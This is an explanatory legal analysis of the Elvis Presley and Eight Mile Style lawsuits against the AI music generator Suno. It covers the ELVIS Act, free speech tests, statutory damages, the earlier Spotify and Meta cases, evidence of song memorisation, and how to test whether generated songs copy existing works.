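*Cairns v. Franklin Mint*, the Princess Diana case, leads a California court to apply Tennessee law because it treats a dead celebrity's right of publicity as personal property, and California generally applies the law of the place where the owner lived to such property. The company that claimed Marilyn Monroe's rights lost under the same approach in *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe* (2012), because her estate had told the tax authorities that she lived in New York, whose law gave her no right of publicity after death. Presley's heirs don't have this problem because he lived at Graceland, in Tennessee, where the right continues after death.

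*Cairns* helps establish that the right exists but does not show that Tennessee can forbid a Massachusetts company from sending a song to someone in Oregon. The Tennessee General Assembly's 2024 text has no clause on conduct in other states, and courts usually presume that a state legislature means to regulate only what happens in its own state.

The plaintiffs could argue that the property is in Tennessee, so an unauthorised use anywhere injures it there. Elvis Presley Enterprises does run its business from Memphis. But on this theory Tennessee would control imitations of its dead singers across the country, including in states that recognise no such right. Suno would object that this exceeds the state's powers. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other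 states. That decision makes Suno's constitutional objection harder to sustain, but it concerned pork sold in California, so it does not show that Tennessee could regulate a transaction entirely outside the state.

Songs that Suno delivered to people in Tennessee are the safest basis for the claim. Oetken accepted that Lovo had plausibly used the actors' voices in New York, because it had many customers there and had not excluded the state from its online marketing. Suno presumably has subscribers in Tennessee too.

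Limiting the claim to Tennessee would greatly reduce its value. About 2 per cent of Americans live there, so even if all of Suno's subscribers were American, the state would account for only about $6 million of Suno's roughly $300 million in annual revenue. Most of that would be unrelated to Presley. The Act sets no minimum award, so the plaintiffs might win the voice claim and recover little. They could still want the injunction, which Suno might find easier to apply to every user than only to those in Tennessee.

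### Free speech

Suno's First Amendment argument in the Isbell case concerned the use of a musician's name to describe a sound. It is less useful for defending the generated song, which may use the voice itself. Oetken's ruling does not address this issue because Lovo did not raise a free speech defence.

California's supreme court developed the best-known test in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was raw material for a new work or "the very sum and substance" of it. The First Amendment protects the work if the artist has added enough to make it mainly his own expression. Saderup lost because his drawing was skilful but literal, and the court thought its value came mainly from the Stooges' fame. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians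 Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains.

This "transformative use" test takes the word "transformative" from the first factor of copyright's fair use defence, but a court applying it considers how the work uses the person, not how a company used the recordings in training. Suno could persuade a court that its training was transformative and still lose under this test.

The federal appeals court for California applied the test to a video game in *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013). The court ruled against the game's maker because the game showed realistic versions of college football players doing what had made them famous. A serious new 1950s-style ballad in a generated Presley voice raises much the same problem. Suno can point out that the tune and lyrics are new, but the game also contained plenty of original work, and the court focused on how it portrayed the player.

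Presley's rights holders can cite *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), in which a federal court in New Jersey considered an Elvis impersonator's stage show. The court thought that a mere imitation, however skilful, lacked enough creativity of its own to earn First Amendment protection from a publicity claim. The decision does not bind a California judge, but its reasoning would apply fairly easily to a generated song whose only attraction is that it sounds like Elvis.

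Other songs would be much easier to defend, such as one in which a user has a fake Presley sing about his estate suing a computer for sounding like him. The imitation is part of the joke, and the Act's exemption for satire and parody would apply to the extent the First Amendment protects the song. The user's contribution matters more here than it did for Section 230, because the user may have written the words that make the imitation a comment on Presley.

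The California test might not decide a claim under Tennessee law. But the appeals court whose region includes Tennessee used that test, alongside others, when it protected a painting of Tiger Woods in *ETW v. Jireh Publishing* (2003), so Suno may face it anyway. Suno might prefer to rely on *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), in which the federal appeals court covering California held that the First Amendment barred a soldier's publicity claim over the film *The Hurt Locker*. The court treated the restriction on the film as one based on its content, which the government can rarely justify. But it distinguished the soldier from people who had built up a marketable performance or identity, as Presley clearly had.

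A ruling on one exhibit would therefore not settle the free speech question for the others. An injunction against everything that sounds like Presley would be difficult to write because it would cover parodies as well as ballads. A judge could instead forbid Suno to respond to requests for Presley's voice, and leave arguments about satire to people who imitate him in other ways.

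## The Eight Mile Style suit, from filing to amendment

Eminem's publishers, Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated, are suing Suno only under federal copyright law, so the uncertainty over the ELVIS Act does not affect their case. They filed their suit over 269 compositions on the same day that Presley's rights holders filed theirs. They amended their complaint about two weeks later, and press accounts disagree about what they added.

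### What Eight Mile Style owns

Eminem's early producers, the Bass Brothers, co-founded Eight Mile Style, according to American Songwriter's *Eminem's Publishing Company Sues Meta for $109 Million Over Copyright Infringement*. The company is not Eminem's own. In a 2025 statement published by the radio station 92.9 NIN, he described it as a company that "administers my early catalog releases".

Sportskeeda dates the catalogue to between 1995 and 2005, which includes "The Real Slim Shady", "Stan", "Without Me" and "Lose Yourself", but not later hits such as "Love the Way You Lie". Eminem's own albums from those years contain fewer than 100 songs, so the list of 269 presumably also includes work with his group D12 and songs for other performers. The publishers should have little trouble finding "Lose Yourself" in Suno's training data, but may have more trouble finding the obscure titles, which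 carry the same maximum damages per song.

The publishers also share the rights to some of the songs with other people. Jeff Bass, one of the brothers, wrote "Lose Yourself" with Eminem and the keyboard player Luis Resto. The chorus of "Stan" comes from Dido's "Thank You", so if Suno generated a song that copied only the chorus, the owners of Dido's song would have the claim.

### The claims and the examples

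The publishers reportedly make the same three federal claims as the owners of the songs in the Elvis suit: infringement, circumvention and removal of rights information. This comes from the ChatGPT-6 reading that Hetzscholdt published, which also says the two suits share lawyers. The Source mentions infringement and rights information but not circumvention.

According to The Source, the publishers allege that Suno took tracks and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. Gerencia 360 Music made similar allegations in August. The lyrics matter more here than in most music cases because they make up much of a rap composition. If Suno copied them from Genius, it copied a protected part of the song even if it never downloaded a recording. A circumvention claim over Genius's lyric pages would be harder to prove, since anyone can open them.

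The clearest example in the original complaint is a generated song that allegedly repeats the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" word for word. That output is much stronger evidence against Suno if its software supplied the words than if the tester pasted them in.

The publishers also allege that users can get around Suno's block on artists' names by describing a style, and that the resulting songs imitate Eminem's flow, cadence and production. Only some of these elements can be part of a composition. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), a flute player sued the Beastie Boys over a six-second sample. The band had licensed the recording but not the composition, so the appeals court for California disregarded what the player's technique had added to his written music, and ruled against him. A judge taking the same approach would disregard Eminem's tone of voice and much of his delivery.

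Eminem's songs have one advantage over Presley's because they date from after 1978, when songwriters could register a composition by depositing a recording instead of sheet music. The rhythm of the rapped words can therefore count as part of the composition if the writers composed it, even though nobody wrote it in musical notation.

Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated have already won a case over an imitation of "Lose Yourself". In 2014 New Zealand's National Party used a stock track called "Eminem Esque" in a campaign advertisement. The High Court in Wellington held in 2017 that the track copied a substantial part of the composition, although it used none of Eminem's words. The judge relied on the combination of the guitar riff, the insistent rhythm, the violins and the piano figure. She awarded NZ$600,000, which an appeal court cut to NZ$225,000 the next year. The decision doesn't bind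 American courts, but it shows that the publishers can argue a case based on the music alone.

### How the damages add up

Press reports give three totals for the suit: $40.35 million in The Source, about $41 million in Entangled Text's *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher file separate* (2026), and $47.7 million in Klein's (2026) *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*. All three are consistent with a list of 269 works. The reporters seem to have counted different claims.

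The $40.35 million covers wilful infringement alone. Adding the maximum of $2,500 per work for circumvention brings the total to $41.02 million, and adding the maximum of $25,000 per work for removing rights information brings it to $47,747,500. Without the circumvention damages, the total would be $47.1 million, so the reported $47.7 million also supports the account that the publishers are suing over circumvention.

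At the same rates, the 859 works in the Elvis suit come to $152,472,500. That figure leaves out the two Tennessee claims, for which the law sets no amount.

| | Eight Mile suit (269 works) | Elvis suit (859 works) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful infringement, at $150,000 | $40,350,000 | $128,850,000 |
| Circumvention, at $2,500 | $672,500 | $2,147,500 |
| Rights information, at $25,000 | $6,725,000 | $21,475,000 |
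| **Maximum for all three** | **$47,747,500** | **$152,472,500** |
| Infringement that is not wilful, at most $30,000 | $8,070,000 | $25,770,000 |
| Ordinary minimum for infringement, at $750 | $201,750 | $644,250 |

The calculation assumes one act of circumvention and one rights-information violation for each work. The real numbers could be higher, because Suno may have downloaded the album version, the radio edit and a live performance of the same song. They could be much lower if the publishers can trace only some of the works to a protected source.

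At minimum statutory damages, the rights-information claim is worth more than the infringement claim. The minimum is $2,500 per violation, compared with $750 per work for infringement, so one violation for each of Eight Mile's 269 works would bring at least $672,500. But this claim is probably the hardest of the three to prove.

#### Wilfulness and the jury

The most the publishers could get for infringement is $40.35 million if they prove wilfulness and $8.07 million otherwise. The award within the permitted range is hard to predict. In an earlier case, a judge in California set damages at $8.8 million for 440 television episodes that Elvin Feltner's stations kept broadcasting after losing the licence to show them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that Feltner had a right to have a jury decide the amount, and the jury awarded $31.68 million.

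#### Registration

An owner can claim statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement or within three months of publication. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the appeals court for California held that a continuing series of similar infringements begins with the first one. If Suno copied a song in 2022 and the owner registered it in 2024, the owner may therefore be unable to claim statutory damages even for the training of a 2025 model.

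This is unlikely to cost Eight Mile much, since a professional publisher has had two decades to register such valuable songs. Most of Presley's early hits should also be safe, because songs published before 1964 needed a registration to renew their copyright. Registration is less certain for the more recent and obscure songs in the Elvis suit. Every 100 works without a timely registration would reduce the maximum by $15 million, though the owners could still seek other remedies for them.

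#### What counts as one work

The law allows only one award per work, however many plaintiffs own it, so Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated can't each collect $150,000 for "Lose Yourself". It also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. An appeals court in New York applied that rule to albums in *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010), and awarded damages per album instead of per song. If a California court applied it the same way, the 269 compositions could count as only a few dozen works.

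That outcome seems unlikely. In Feltner's case, the Ninth Circuit treated each episode of a series as a separate work because each had its own economic value. Most songs easily meet that test, since people license and stream them individually.

#### Co-owners who have made deals

Shared ownership could also cut the total. A co-owner of a song can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as it shares the proceeds. BMG has licensed compositions to Suno, so Suno may have permission to use any of the 269 songs in which BMG controls a share, if the licence covers them. Suno could make the same argument in the Elvis suit.

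Such a licence would help Suno more with future use than with past copying. In *Davis v. Blige* (2007), an appeals court in New York held that one co-owner can't cancel another's existing infringement claim by granting a licence afterwards. California judges don't have to follow that decision, but its reasoning would protect Eight Mile from a settlement someone else signed.

### The November amendment

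The publishers had amended their complaint by 22 November. A plaintiff can generally amend once without permission early in a case, so the amendment doesn't mean a judge has approved the new material.

The two published accounts of the amendment disagree about what the number 108 refers to. Klein reports that the publishers added 108 tracks they say Suno used to train its generator. Zazoom Social News' *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026) instead describes 108 songs that Suno generated using lyrics or musical elements from 26 of the publishers' works. Neither source is strong, because Klein writes for a music magazine and Zazoom is an Italian aggregator that was summarising another site's story.

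The damages figure fits the Italian version better. If the publishers had added 108 compositions to the original 269, the maximum would have risen by about $19 million, to $66.9 million, but Klein reports that it stayed at $47.7 million. The publishers would have had little reason to list 108 more works without seeking damages for them. Adding generated songs would have given them more evidence without changing the number of works in the suit. Klein may have mistaken the generated tracks for training material, although only the amended complaint could settle this.

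If the 108 items are generated songs, they average about four for each of the 26 works. They would greatly strengthen the claim over Suno's output for those works, but 26 is only about a tenth of the list. For the rest, the case would still depend mainly on the claim that Suno copied the works for training, and therefore on the fair use dispute.

According to Klein, the amended complaint also calls Suno's public denials of infringement "false". Proof that Suno's executives knew the denials were untrue would support the publishers' case for wilfulness. But a company that believes its training was fair use can sincerely deny infringing, so the publishers would do better to challenge specific factual statements, such as a claim that the generator does not repeat existing lyrics.

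### Eminem's voice

Klein reports that the amended complaint accuses Suno of stealing Eminem's voice and likeness. The complaint makes no separate claim over either, presumably because those rights belong to Eminem. A contract to publish someone's songs does not normally transfer the rights to their voice or likeness.

Eminem could bring such a claim himself. Michigan, where he lives, recognises a right of publicity in its case law, and courts have read it broadly. In *Carson v. Here's Johnny* (1983), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan let the talk-show host Johnny Carson sue a company that rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, though the company had used neither his full name nor his picture. A California statute bars unauthorised use of a living person's voice in advertising or on products. Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets some record companies, but not music publishers, sue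 over an artist's voice.

Nothing suggests that Eminem plans to sue. When Eight Mile sued Meta in 2025, he said the suit "came from them, not me". The publishers can't rely on his cooperation, and if they added a claim they don't own, Suno would easily defeat it early in the case.

They can still use the imitations as evidence. A song that sounds like Eminem may suggest that Suno trained on his recordings, though how strongly depends on what the user asked for. The resemblance could also help them show market harm, since a listener or advertiser who wants an Eminem song is more likely to accept a substitute that sounds like him. But they must show harm to the market for the compositions, and Suno can argue that competition from a new song in a fake Eminem voice doesn't count.

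### The Spotify case

Eight Mile sued Spotify in federal court in Nashville in August 2019, alleging that the service had streamed its songs billions of times without a licence. According to Fortune (2019), the publisher said Spotify had treated "Lose Yourself" as a song whose owner it could not identify, and called that "absurd" for an Oscar-winning number-one song. It noted that 32 million people followed Eminem on the service. Fortune calculated that Spotify could have owed about $36 million, at $150,000 per song.

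Judge Aleta Trauger ruled for Spotify in 2024, even though she found it had no valid licence for the songs. Spotify had been paying royalties through Kobalt Music Group, which collected money for Eight Mile. But Eight Mile had given another company, Bridgeport Music, the right to license the songs in the United States, and had done little to make this clear to Spotify. Trauger held that Eight Mile could not let Spotify keep believing it was dealing with the right company and then sue for infringement. Even if Spotify had been liable, Kobalt would have had to cover the cost, according to The Music Network. Piracy Monitor's *$109M lawsuit filed against Meta by Eight Mile Style* cites industry reports that the judge accused Eight Mile of trying to enrich itself and abuse the legal system.

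Eight Mile therefore lost because of its own conduct, not because someone else owned the songs. Suno will find that defence hard to reuse, because Spotify thought it had a licence and was paying for it, whereas Suno has argued that its training needs no licence. For the same reason, the criticism of Eight Mile's conduct towards Spotify has little bearing on whether Suno copied Eight Mile's songs.

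The case does give Suno a reason to ask for the contracts between Eight Mile, Kobalt and Bridgeport, because a company that has handed its licensing to others must be able to show that it kept a right it can sue over. Two rules help Eight Mile. A registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence of ownership unless the defendant disproves it, and the copyright statute lets a "beneficial owner" sue, such as a songwriter who has transferred the legal title in return for royalties. Eight Mile could still lose individual songs from the list if a contract is missing.

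### The Meta case

On 30 May 2025 Eight Mile sued Meta in Michigan over 243 songs. The publisher said Meta had put them in its own audio libraries without a licence, so that people could add clips of them to posts. Complete Music Update's *Eminem publisher sues Meta* (2025) reports Eight Mile's argument that, because of these libraries, Meta could not use the legal protection for services that merely host what their users upload. Meta replied that it had been negotiating in good faith when the publisher chose to sue.

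Eight Mile's suit against Meta demanded $150,000 per song per platform, according to Hypebeast's *Eminem's Music Publishing Company Sues Meta for Unauthorized Use of Music*, which comes to $109.35 million for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Multiplying by platform looks doubtful, because the statute allows one award per work for all infringements by the same defendant, and Meta owns all three services. On that reading, the maximum would be $36.45 million. The $47.7 million demand against Suno doesn't have this problem, since it adds awards for three different legal wrongs.

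Meta asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025. It called the publisher "notoriously litigious" and its complaint "remarkably short on specifics", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves to Toss 'Litigious' Eminem Publisher's Copyright Case* (2025). Meta said Eight Mile had identified infringements of only two of the 243 songs, and had not explained when or where the infringement happened or who was responsible.

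In June 2026 Judge Brandy McMillion let the direct infringement claim proceed for all 243 songs. Bloomberg Law's *Eminem Publisher Advances Core Copyright Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported that she found Eight Mile's allegation that Meta had reproduced the songs and stored them in its music libraries sufficient. She also ruled that Eight Mile had not adequately supported its claims for contributory and vicarious infringement, which would have made Meta liable for other people's infringement.

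The ruling helps Eight Mile's training claim against Suno. The publisher has again listed songs and alleged that the defendant itself copied them, so it probably doesn't need to describe each act of copying before seeing Suno's files. To win damages, though, it will have to match the listed songs to those files.

The claim over generated songs is closer to the part of the Meta case that failed. If a court decided that users, not Suno, make the copies, Eight Mile would need to prove that Suno was responsible for what those users did. Eight Mile does not appear to have brought such a claim, and it would need details of particular users' infringements to support one. Songs that the publishers' testers generated might not be enough, because an owner who asks for a copy of its own song has arguably consented to it.

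## Suno's response and what the generated songs can prove

Suno first responded to the two suits in a statement to the press. According to Henderson, Suno said that it does "not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs", uses outside companies to help screen uploaded audio and lyrics, and will keep adding safeguards. *貓王與阿姆作品權利方分別控告Suno AI音樂爭議進入美國法院* (林, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which Suno added that it helps people make original music and prohibits unauthorised use of artists' work. Both groups of plaintiffs accuse Suno of making false public statements, and both offer generated songs as evidence. The songs are direct evidence of whether some of those statements are true, but less direct evidence of what Suno used for training.

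### What the statement promises

Suno does filter lyrics. *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), a study of copying by AI music and video generators, includes a screenshot of Suno rejecting lyrics because they "contain copyrighted material". Suno also rejected the original Spanish words of "15 Besos" when Gerencia 360's lawyers tried them. So "We do not allow" accurately describes Suno's rules. But the plaintiffs' examples suggest that the rules sometimes fail, in which case the statement would mislead anyone who took it to mean that nobody can get Presley's voice from Suno.

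The statement only loosely applies to the plaintiffs' test, which used Presley's name in the lyrics. It refers to screening lyrics for "potential misuse", and naming Elvis isn't misuse in itself.

Suno's denial that it repeats other people's melodies, reported by So, is easier to challenge. The denial is about the songs Suno generates, so a single close match to an existing tune would disprove it.

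林 distinguishes limits on what users enter from whether the output resembles someone's work. Every specific safeguard in Suno's statement applies to what users enter. Suno could also compare each finished song with known melodies, but ordinary audio fingerprinting recognises particular recordings and would miss a new performance of the same tune. Software that recognises cover versions would do better but would still make some mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one song in a thousand, Suno would block about 7,000 legitimate songs a day.

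Suno's terms of service also forbid users from misleading people into thinking someone was involved in a song when they weren't. This might discourage a user from selling a fake Presley single as genuine. But the ELVIS Act can apply to an imitation even when nobody is fooled.

If Suno strengthens its filters now, the plaintiffs probably can't cite the change as proof of earlier wrongdoing, because federal evidence rules generally bar that. But each change makes the plaintiffs' tests harder to repeat, and Suno is already retiring its older models, so the plaintiffs will need access to preserved copies of the models they tested.

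### How a model can repeat a song without storing it

When a model trains on a song, each adjustment to its internal numbers makes the song's next piece of sound slightly more probable after the pieces before it. A hit that appears hundreds of times in the training data, in album versions, live performances and covers, produces hundreds of adjustments in roughly the same direction. If a user later enters the lyrics, the model may assign the original tune the highest probability. Each note it generates then makes the next note of that tune more probable, so the model can reproduce the song without containing an audio file of it.

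A model can reproduce a melody more easily than a recording. Suppose it picks the right next element 99% of the time. It would get through a 30-note melody without a mistake about 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). If it generated sound in 50 steps a second, ten seconds of the exact recording would require 500 correct choices, and it would succeed less than 1% of the time. Real systems have more leeway because a listener may not notice a slightly wrong sound, but the difference helps explain how a generated song can have a familiar tune without reproducing the original record.

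Models also have too little room to memorise everything. Suno has not disclosed the size of its models, but one with 10 billion parameters would typically take up about 20 gigabytes, or 1,000 bytes for each of 20 million songs. An MP3 of one song is several million bytes. A written melody could fit into 1,000 bytes, but the model also needs that space for everything else it has learned. It will probably memorise the songs that recur most often in its training data and keep little of the others. A convincing copy of "All Shook Up" would therefore be weak evidence that the model had memorised the more obscure works in the Elvis suit.

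A model can imitate a voice without memorising any particular song. Presley made hundreds of recordings, and a network can learn the tone, vibrato, accent and phrasing they share, then apply them to a new tune. Songs that mention Elvis in their lyrics often imitate his music, so his name in the lyrics could lead a model to imitate his sound even if Suno left artists' names out of its training labels, as it says it did. This could explain the plaintiffs' test results, but nobody outside Suno has shown that it does.

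### The *Bob's Confetti* study

Roh and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of California San Diego, gave Suno lyrics that sounded like those of famous songs but used different words. They did not specify a melody. They asked for "rap" for three rap songs and described no style for the other eight. They generated three versions of each song and used an audio model from OpenAI to compare them with the originals, scoring several kinds of similarity from 0 to 1.

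The 11 songs happen to include one from each of the November suits.

| Lyrics entered | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Singer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike of "Can't Help Falling in Love" | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Sound-alike of "Lose Yourself" | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Average for all 11 songs | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Control: same meaning, different sound | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | not reported |
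| Control: random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | not reported |

The Presley result is good evidence of memorisation, since the testers supplied neither the tune nor the real words. The Eminem result is much weaker evidence. The melody score for "Lose Yourself" is slightly below the average for the control lyrics that kept only a song's meaning. Its rhythm score is far higher than the control's, but lyrics with the same syllables and stresses as the original would give almost any performance a similar rhythm.

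For both songs, the singer's identity scored lower than the melody. The study therefore supports the publishers' claims better than the claim over Presley's voice. But the testers did not name Presley or ask for a voice like his, so their results do not contradict exhibits made with different prompts.

The study's abstract reports an average similarity of 91%, but a better summary of the results is the 11 songs' average of about 76% on the same three musical measures. The controls are small, with six generated songs for random words and eight for paraphrases, and do not cover all the songs in the main test.

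The AI model used as the judge might also recognise a song from the sound of its words and raise its scores for the music. The researchers checked that it gave much higher scores to matching pairs of songs than to mismatched ones, but the mismatched pairs also had different words, so this doesn't rule out the problem. Their listening test is more reassuring, because they told people to ignore the lyrics and the ratings still agreed well with the model's. However, a separate tool for recognising covers gave the Presley imitations 0.49 on a scale where lower means closer, which tied for the weakest match of the 11 songs.

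The researchers also gave Suno the original lyrics of two Cantonese songs, by the band Beyond and the singer Eason Chan. The results scored 0.99 and 0.90 for melody, and 0.97 and 0.95 for the singer's identity. Suno's models can apparently associate a singer with a song, at least when given the real words. The researchers then gave YuE, an openly available music model, the original words of "Lose Yourself" and asked for an uplifting female pop vocal. The result still scored 0.95 for the singer's identity but only 0.40 for melody, the opposite of the pattern expected from a memorised tune.

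Other studies have found memorisation. Roh and colleagues cite evidence that Meta's MusicGen can reproduce fragments of its training data when prompted with samples from it. They also cite an experiment in which inaudible watermarks in training audio reappeared in a model's output. These findings do not show how often copying happens in normal use. In 2023, Google's researchers gave their MusicLM generator the openings of clips from its training data and found approximate matches for about 1% of them and exact matches for far fewer. The clips came from across the training data, so the rate could be much higher for famous songs.

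### Working back from a generated song to its source

#### The words

Even if Suno's software, rather than the tester, supplied the words in Eight Mile's "Lose Yourself" example, they might have come from a separate language model that writes lyrics. The song is widely quoted online, so such a model could learn its words without training on the recording.

#### The tune

If the tester entered only lyrics, a matching melody is better evidence than matching words. The longer and more unusual the match, the stronger the evidence. Two songs can easily share four notes of a common scale by chance, but they are much less likely to share a whole verse with the same odd leaps. Some matches also have an older source. For example, a model could have learned part of the melody of "Can't Help Falling in Love" from recordings of "Plaisir d'amour".

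#### The number of attempts

The number of attempts in GEMA's Munich tests ranged from four to 176. If each generated song had a 1% chance of being an accidental close match, a tester would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one such match in four attempts and about an 83% chance in 176. The real chance of an accidental match is unknown, but a court needs to know how many songs the testers discarded because more attempts make such a match more likely.

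Press reports on the November suits do not give the total number of songs the testers generated. Klein argues that the 108 tracks in Eight Mile's amended complaint are enough to establish a pattern, "which is what an accident cannot produce". If these are generated songs, whether they establish a pattern depends on whether the testers made 150 songs or 15,000. It also depends on how close the matches are, because one long matching melody is stronger evidence of copying than any number of vague resemblances.

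Suno may find it hard to make the plaintiffs disclose their failed tests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), another judge in the same court ruled that authors did not have to hand over prompts and results that their lawyers had left out of the complaint, because these would reveal the lawyers' thinking. Suno could search its own records instead, if it can identify the testers' accounts.

#### Cover versions

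A model might have learned a Presley song from someone else's recording. UB40 had a worldwide hit with "Can't Help Falling in Love" in 1993, and many other singers have recorded it. A model trained on several versions would probably produce a close melody with a less similar voice, as in the *Bob's Confetti* results.

This possibility helps Suno much less against a publisher than against a record company, because UB40's record contains the same composition. It could still affect the circumvention claim, because Suno may have obtained the cover from a source without a technical lock. It also makes v6 harder to judge, since Warner's licensed catalogue presumably includes covers of songs the plaintiffs own. A licence for those recordings would not by itself permit use of the compositions.

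#### The voice

A generated voice that sounds like Presley suggests that Suno trained on recordings of Presley or of his many imitators. Which of these is true may not matter for the ELVIS Act claim, because the Act covers a simulated voice regardless of whose recordings the model was trained on.

### Evidence that would settle more

#### Training records

Records of the training data could largely replace inferring copying from generated songs. If Suno's files include a recording of "Stan", Eight Mile does not need an imitation of "Stan" to show that Suno copied it. The labels have already used this method to identify their own recordings, by artists "from Billy Joel to Billie Eilish", according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*.

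Publishers have a harder search because dozens of performers may have recorded the same composition. Audio fingerprints will find only the versions in the comparison database, so the publishers will also have to search for titles, lyrics and melodies. The original web addresses would help them prove how Suno obtained each file.

Bright Data might have some of that information, and the November plaintiffs can demand documents from it without suing it. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by Blurred Lines lawyer Richard Busch* reports that the company maintains the law recognises access to public web data. Gerencia 360 and Round Hill Music dropped Bright Data from their suits "without prejudice", according to PayAuthors, so they can sue it again.

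Training records would show that Suno had access to the song, which makes it less plausible that a close match was created independently, but they would not prove that a particular output infringes.

#### Expert comparison

A musicologist can write out the melodies of the original and the generated song and compare the pitches, note lengths and harmonies. The comparison should include older songs, because a feature that appears in dozens of them is weak evidence of copying from any one. For "Lose Yourself", an expert would also have to separate rhythmic similarities that come from the composition from those that come from entering the same lyrics.

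The voice claims need a blind listening test like the one that would help Isbell's group, but with tribute singers mixed in. The test should use new lyrics that do not mention Presley, since a famous song or his name could prompt listeners to identify him. Vocal-similarity software might support the results, but the Act's phrase "readily identifiable" suggests that listeners' reactions matter more.

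#### Repeated trials

A convincing test would fix the prompts and the definition of a match before generating any songs, use unreleased songs as a control, and report every result. If Suno matched famous tunes in 40 of 100 attempts and unreleased tunes in none, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Finding no matches in 100 attempts would not prove that Suno never produces them, because the true rate could still be about 3%.

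One very close, long match can show that a model has memorised a song, but not how often ordinary users receive copies, which matters more for market harm and for whether an injunction is justified. Suno's records of users' requests would be better evidence of that frequency. In the newspapers' suit against OpenAI in New York, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, so the plaintiffs have a precedent for requesting a large sample.

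### Both suits in early December 2026

Judge Rita Lin now has both the Elvis and Eight Mile suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported by 2 December that she was presiding over all five music cases against Suno in the Northern District of California. Round Hill filed the earliest of the known cases on 17 August, and the court linked Gerencia 360's suit to Round Hill's on 9 October. The fifth case may be Reservoir Media's, since Richard Busch reportedly represents Reservoir against Suno too.

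The court relates cases when they overlap so much that separate judges might duplicate work or reach conflicting results. The cases remain separate, each with its own claims and evidence, but Lin can coordinate their schedules. A ruling for or against Round Hill or Gerencia would probably show how she will treat the same arguments in the November suits.

No report published before early December mentions a formal answer from Suno or a motion to transfer, pause or dismiss either November suit. Suno might try what it did in *Woulard*, the proposed class action in Illinois. In January, Suno (2026) asked the court to dismiss that case because it lacked jurisdiction over the company and was the wrong venue, or else to transfer it. The case was still before Judge Andrea Wood in Illinois when the tracker counted the suits. Suno could make similar arguments in California, but its San Francisco office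 would make them harder to win. Transferring only the November suits would also separate them from the three related cases.

Suno could instead ask Lin to wait for Judge Saylor's fair use ruling in Massachusetts. According to PayAuthors, Suno has already asked Saylor to pause the labels' second suit, partly because the first might determine whether their market dilution theory is valid. Summary judgment motions in the first suit are not due until 22 June 2027, so a pause in California could last well over six months. The publishers could object that Saylor's ruling would not bind them, and Elvis Presley Enterprises could object that it would not resolve the claims over Presley's voice.

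Suno's next deadline depends on when and how it received the complaints. Federal rules normally give a defendant 21 days to respond after formal delivery, or 60 days after the plaintiff asks it to waive formal delivery, if it agrees. If the plaintiffs asked on the day they sued and Suno agreed, its response would be due on 5 January 2027. Eight Mile's amendment could change the date in that suit. In this court, the two sides can also usually extend the time to respond without asking the judge. The plaintiffs generally have until 4 February 2027 to deliver the original complaints.
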